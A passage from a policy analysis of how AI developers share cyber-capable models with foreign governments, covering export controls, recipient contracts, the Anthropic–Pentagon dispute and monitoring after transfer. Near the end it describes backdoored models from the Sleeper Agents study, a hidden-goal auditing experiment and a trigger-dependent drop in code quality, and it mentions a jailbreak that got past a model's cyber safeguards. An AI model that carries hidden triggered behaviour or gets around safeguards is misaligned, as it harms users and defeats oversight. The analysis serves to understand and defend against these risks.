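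A ban on all foreigners spares officials from ranking governments, and neither of two rival states can complain that the other got the model. But both may still suspect that the United States is keeping an advantage for itself, and cyber defenders in both countries lose a tool for fixing software that Americans also use.

Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach, in which the department would set out the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. Developers would then know which models needed a licence, although officials would still have to decide which countries could get one.

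Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no trusted process for judging these risks and no proportionate remedies, so it resorts to blunt ones. In June, the department could have taken a milder step by asking for a pause in public access to Fable 5 while known foreign agencies went on using, or preparing to use, Mythos 5. The reported jailbreak got around Fable's cyber safeguards, which Mythos didn't have. If the department was worried about those agencies, it needed evidence about each of them, which the Fable jailbreak didn't provide.

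## Conditions on the recipient and checks after the transfer

Once export law allows a transfer, the supplier has to choose recipients, agree terms with them and later check whether they comply. Anthropic chose about 200 organisations for Project Glasswing between April and June 2026 and published only one fairly clear reason for its choices.

### How suppliers choose recipients

That reason is the damage an attack on the recipient's software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. The company estimated that, in most cases, a major attack on a single partner could affect more than 100 million people. If Anthropic used that figure as a strict minimum, Norway's hospitals could not qualify on their own, but a company that writes software for hospitals in many countries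 might.

Anthropic has disclosed much less about how it judges trust. Each new partner must meet its "security requirements" before getting access, but the announcement doesn't describe those requirements or name the partners. The partners include Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have explained which of NATO's 32 member governments would be told about the flaws the alliance finds.

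Since the summer, Anthropic has probably not made these choices alone. Under the June executive order, developers and the US government together select "trusted partners" for early access. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* gives the stated aims as secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that partner lists would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called participation voluntary. Even so, a developer would probably ask the government before adding a foreign agency to its list.

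Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials were expected to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk in the unpublished framework. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America, but a foreign ministry that wanted to join would not know whether it could apply.

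Allied governments sought access to top US AI models at the G7 summit in Evian, France, days after the US order of 12 June. Some of them suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, and The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that it might have admitted either countries or companies. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) adds that the partners would have been few and exempt from the ban on foreigners. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders on the last day to discuss access, according to the G7 Research Group. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders' joint statement asked officials to study AI's effects on financial stability and jobs, while the scheme itself was still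 under discussion. No criteria or list of members appears to have followed. The United States lifted the ban two weeks later, which removed the most urgent reason for a scheme but left allies with no agreed way to get access to the next model.

OpenAI also makes agreements with whole countries through OpenAI for Countries, a programme launched in May 2025 in coordination with the US government. It offers help with local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic" AI, but its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, so OpenAI can't have strictly required partners to be democracies. Britain's agreement of July 2025, which is public and not legally binding, covers possible uses in public services and sharing technical information with UK AISI. These agreements mostly concern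 ordinary products, so they are a poor guide to who could get a model with its cyber safeguards lifted.

### Terms a supplier can set

Suppose a supplier gives a national cybersecurity agency a model that can find serious software flaws. The contract could include five kinds of condition:

- **Permitted uses.** At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic described the purpose as defensive work, such as scanning partners' own code and open-source software. A stricter contract would also say how soon the agency must report each flaw to the software's maker.
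- **Named users.** The supplier gives accounts only to people the agency has identified. This makes a shared login easier to notice, but an intelligence service may refuse to name its staff to a foreign company.
- **No onward transfer.** The agency may not pass on its access or the model's answers. The contract has to define this carefully, because an agency may have promised to share threats with its allies, and it can't get a flaw repaired without telling somebody.
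- **Logging.** The contract settles who records the requests, how long the records last and who may read them.
- **Suspension.** The supplier can cut off access, either at once or after giving notice, if the agency breaks the other terms.

Suspension matters most because the other remedies are weak. A company that sues a foreign government may face a claim of immunity, and winning damages wouldn't undo an intrusion.

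Suppliers also relax their terms for governments they trust. In 2024 Anthropic published exceptions that let selected agencies use its models for lawful foreign-intelligence analysis, while keeping its bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Whether such bans stay in place depends on how strongly the government wants them removed.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

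Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about two such bans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the court's opinion, recounts the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Within two weeks, Hegseth had formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon had ordered its removal within 180 days.

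Both sides could agree that the military must obey the law and still disagree about the "all lawful uses" clause, because its limits change whenever Congress changes the law or government lawyers reinterpret it. Anthropic wanted two limits that would not change with the law. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The department feared that a restricted model might fail during an operation.

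Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, which challenged each in a different court. According to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the San Francisco case concerns 10 U.S.C. § 3252. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under that law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it.

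The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation, which rests on a 2018 supply chain security law. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic had argued the department contradicted itself by calling Claude a risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

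Anthropic has asked all the court's judges to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. No decision appears to have been reported by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law still stands.

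The appeals court did not rule that a company must accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. Few foreign governments could do a supplier that much damage, so most would have to accept the supplier's terms or find another model.

In June the US government turned its position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing.

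Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it similarly. The memorandum itself is less direct. It does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses", and a clause that forbids a use doesn't give the company any technical means of preventing it. However, a refusal trained into the model or the right to close an account might count as such a means.

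A foreign government could copy this policy and demand that no American company be able to switch off its systems. The supplier would then have to give up its strongest remedy for misuse. The United States has concluded that it can't accept this dependence itself, which makes it harder to tell allies to accept it.

### What a supplier can check afterwards

Export officials check physical goods in person. An American officer may visit a foreign factory, find the machine named in the licence, check its serial number and ask what it is making. These visits depend on the host government, and in China they need the commerce ministry's cooperation. Since 2022, the US Commerce Department's policy has been to restrict trade with companies whose government stalls a check for 60 days.

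Even friendly countries are hard to inspect thoroughly. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the roughly $1.7 billion in American weapons for Ukraine that required individual tracking. The United States could not confirm where all the weapons were, though this is not evidence that anyone diverted them.

A visit would reveal even less about a model. An inspector in a data centre can count chips but can't see what the model is doing on them or rule out a second copy. When the supplier hosts the model, it can watch use continuously:

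| Condition | On the supplier's servers | On a closed government network |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Supplier can search requests for misuse, but may misjudge their purpose | Supplier relies on the government's own records |
| Named users | Supplier sees each account and login | Government controls the accounts |
| No onward transfer | Supplier may notice a shared account, but can't follow saved answers | Supplier sees neither the answers nor any copies of the weights |
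| Suspension | Takes effect at once | Needs the government's cooperation or a technical lock it can't defeat |

A supplier that hosts a service can detect misuse only if it checks for it. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the company also promises not to read customers' files, so it investigated using its own business records. It found support for parts of the report and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. By then, the Guardian reported, the unit had moved the data elsewhere. Microsoft could disable the services because it hosted them, but it investigated only after journalists reported the surveillance.

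On a classified or sovereign network, the supplier also loses the chance to learn from misuse. If officials find a new jailbreak, the supplier's engineers may never hear of it and so can't update the classifiers. The two sides could agree that the government will release summary figures, or that some of the supplier's staff will get security clearances and work on site. Both arrangements help an honest recipient prove its good faith, but a dishonest one can edit the figures, and cleared staff who see abuse may break the law if they report it to their employer.

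### What the recipient worries about

The recipient also has reasons to distrust the supplier. The most obvious, after the June order, is that service could stop suddenly. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and prepare for losing important AI systems, which is good advice for governments too. A contract can require months of notice before the supplier withdraws a model for commercial reasons, but it can't make an American company defy an American export order. A downloadable model gives better protection as a backup if officials practise with it. It could take over letter-writing with little trouble, but a team searching for software flaws would probably notice a loss of quality.

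A government may also worry about who reads its requests. If a cybersecurity agency asks about one old program every day for a month, the supplier can guess what the country's networks run on. Anthropic offers an option to keep no data, which leaves less to read later. But the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

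The sealed processor areas that can protect a model's weights could also protect a government's requests, but not perfectly. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's versions with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data centre's operator has.

The hardest worry to settle is that the model might contain hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A foreign government could fear that mentioning its own ministries would trigger hidden behaviour in the model it receives. If one request in a million contained the trigger, a tester who sent 10,000 random requests would have about a 1% chance of including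 it.

Such behaviour need not be deliberate. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek intended this and suggested it might be a side effect of political training, but the user would get worse code either way.

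Researchers have had some success in finding hidden behaviour when they can see inside a model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send requests, failed. A government with an ordinary account can also only send requests. It could ask for deeper access for a few trusted testers, or have people and other tools check code the model writes before using it. Neither precaution can prove that the model has no hidden behaviour.

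### Recipients that distrust each other

AI companies have mostly dealt with rivalry between countries by excluding some of them entirely. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere whose majority owners are in China. Exclusion does not help a supplier that wants to serve both Greece and Turkey, which belong to NATO but dispute parts of the Aegean Sea. No AI supplier appears to have published a rule for serving two customers that distrust each other.

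Governments that sell weapons have had to decide such cases for decades. For many years Congress kept American military aid to Greece and Turkey at a ratio of about seven to ten, and each country could see what the other received. A supplier of AI could likewise give both governments the same model version on the same day, with the same safeguards and the same duty to report flaws, and publish those terms. Neither could then complain of favouritism, and each would have less reason to assume the worst about the other's access. Equal terms would still favour the country with more engineers. Both governments would also have to accept that one company sees their requests, and each might suspect the company of sharing them with the other.

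Supporters of alliance-based terms argue that allies are easier to monitor and more likely to use the model against shared threats. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) lists stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China as a benefit of the G7 scheme. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, France saw a danger in denying allies the models when they needed to protect their energy, water and health networks. Some American arms policy already works this way. By law, sales to other Middle Eastern countries must not undermine Israel's military advantage over its neighbours.

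Being an ally is only a rough guide to whether a government can safely be given a model. A rival's hospital regulator may be more careful than an ally with poor computer security. Allies do not always get good terms either. Stan reported that in September the White House wanted to review new models before British testers received them. Sharing only with allies would also give other states a strong reason to build their own models or download Chinese ones.

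Withholding a model from every foreign government avoids choosing between them. The United States has never exported its F-22 fighter, even to Japan, which wanted it. This approach suits abilities that few defenders need, such as designing a dangerous virus. It is much harder to justify for finding software flaws, because every country has hospitals to protect from cyberattacks. Withholding may also work only for a short time. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

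For defence, the supplier can sometimes avoid the choice by giving the model to the companies that make the software. Many of Glasswing's newer partners maintain code that governments around the world rely on. Greece and Turkey, for example, can both install a repair from one of these companies without access to the model. Repairs are slow, though. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and fixing them as the bottleneck. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw, so the country that installs it last is exposed for longest. Outside companies also can't repair software that a state has written for itself and keeps secret.
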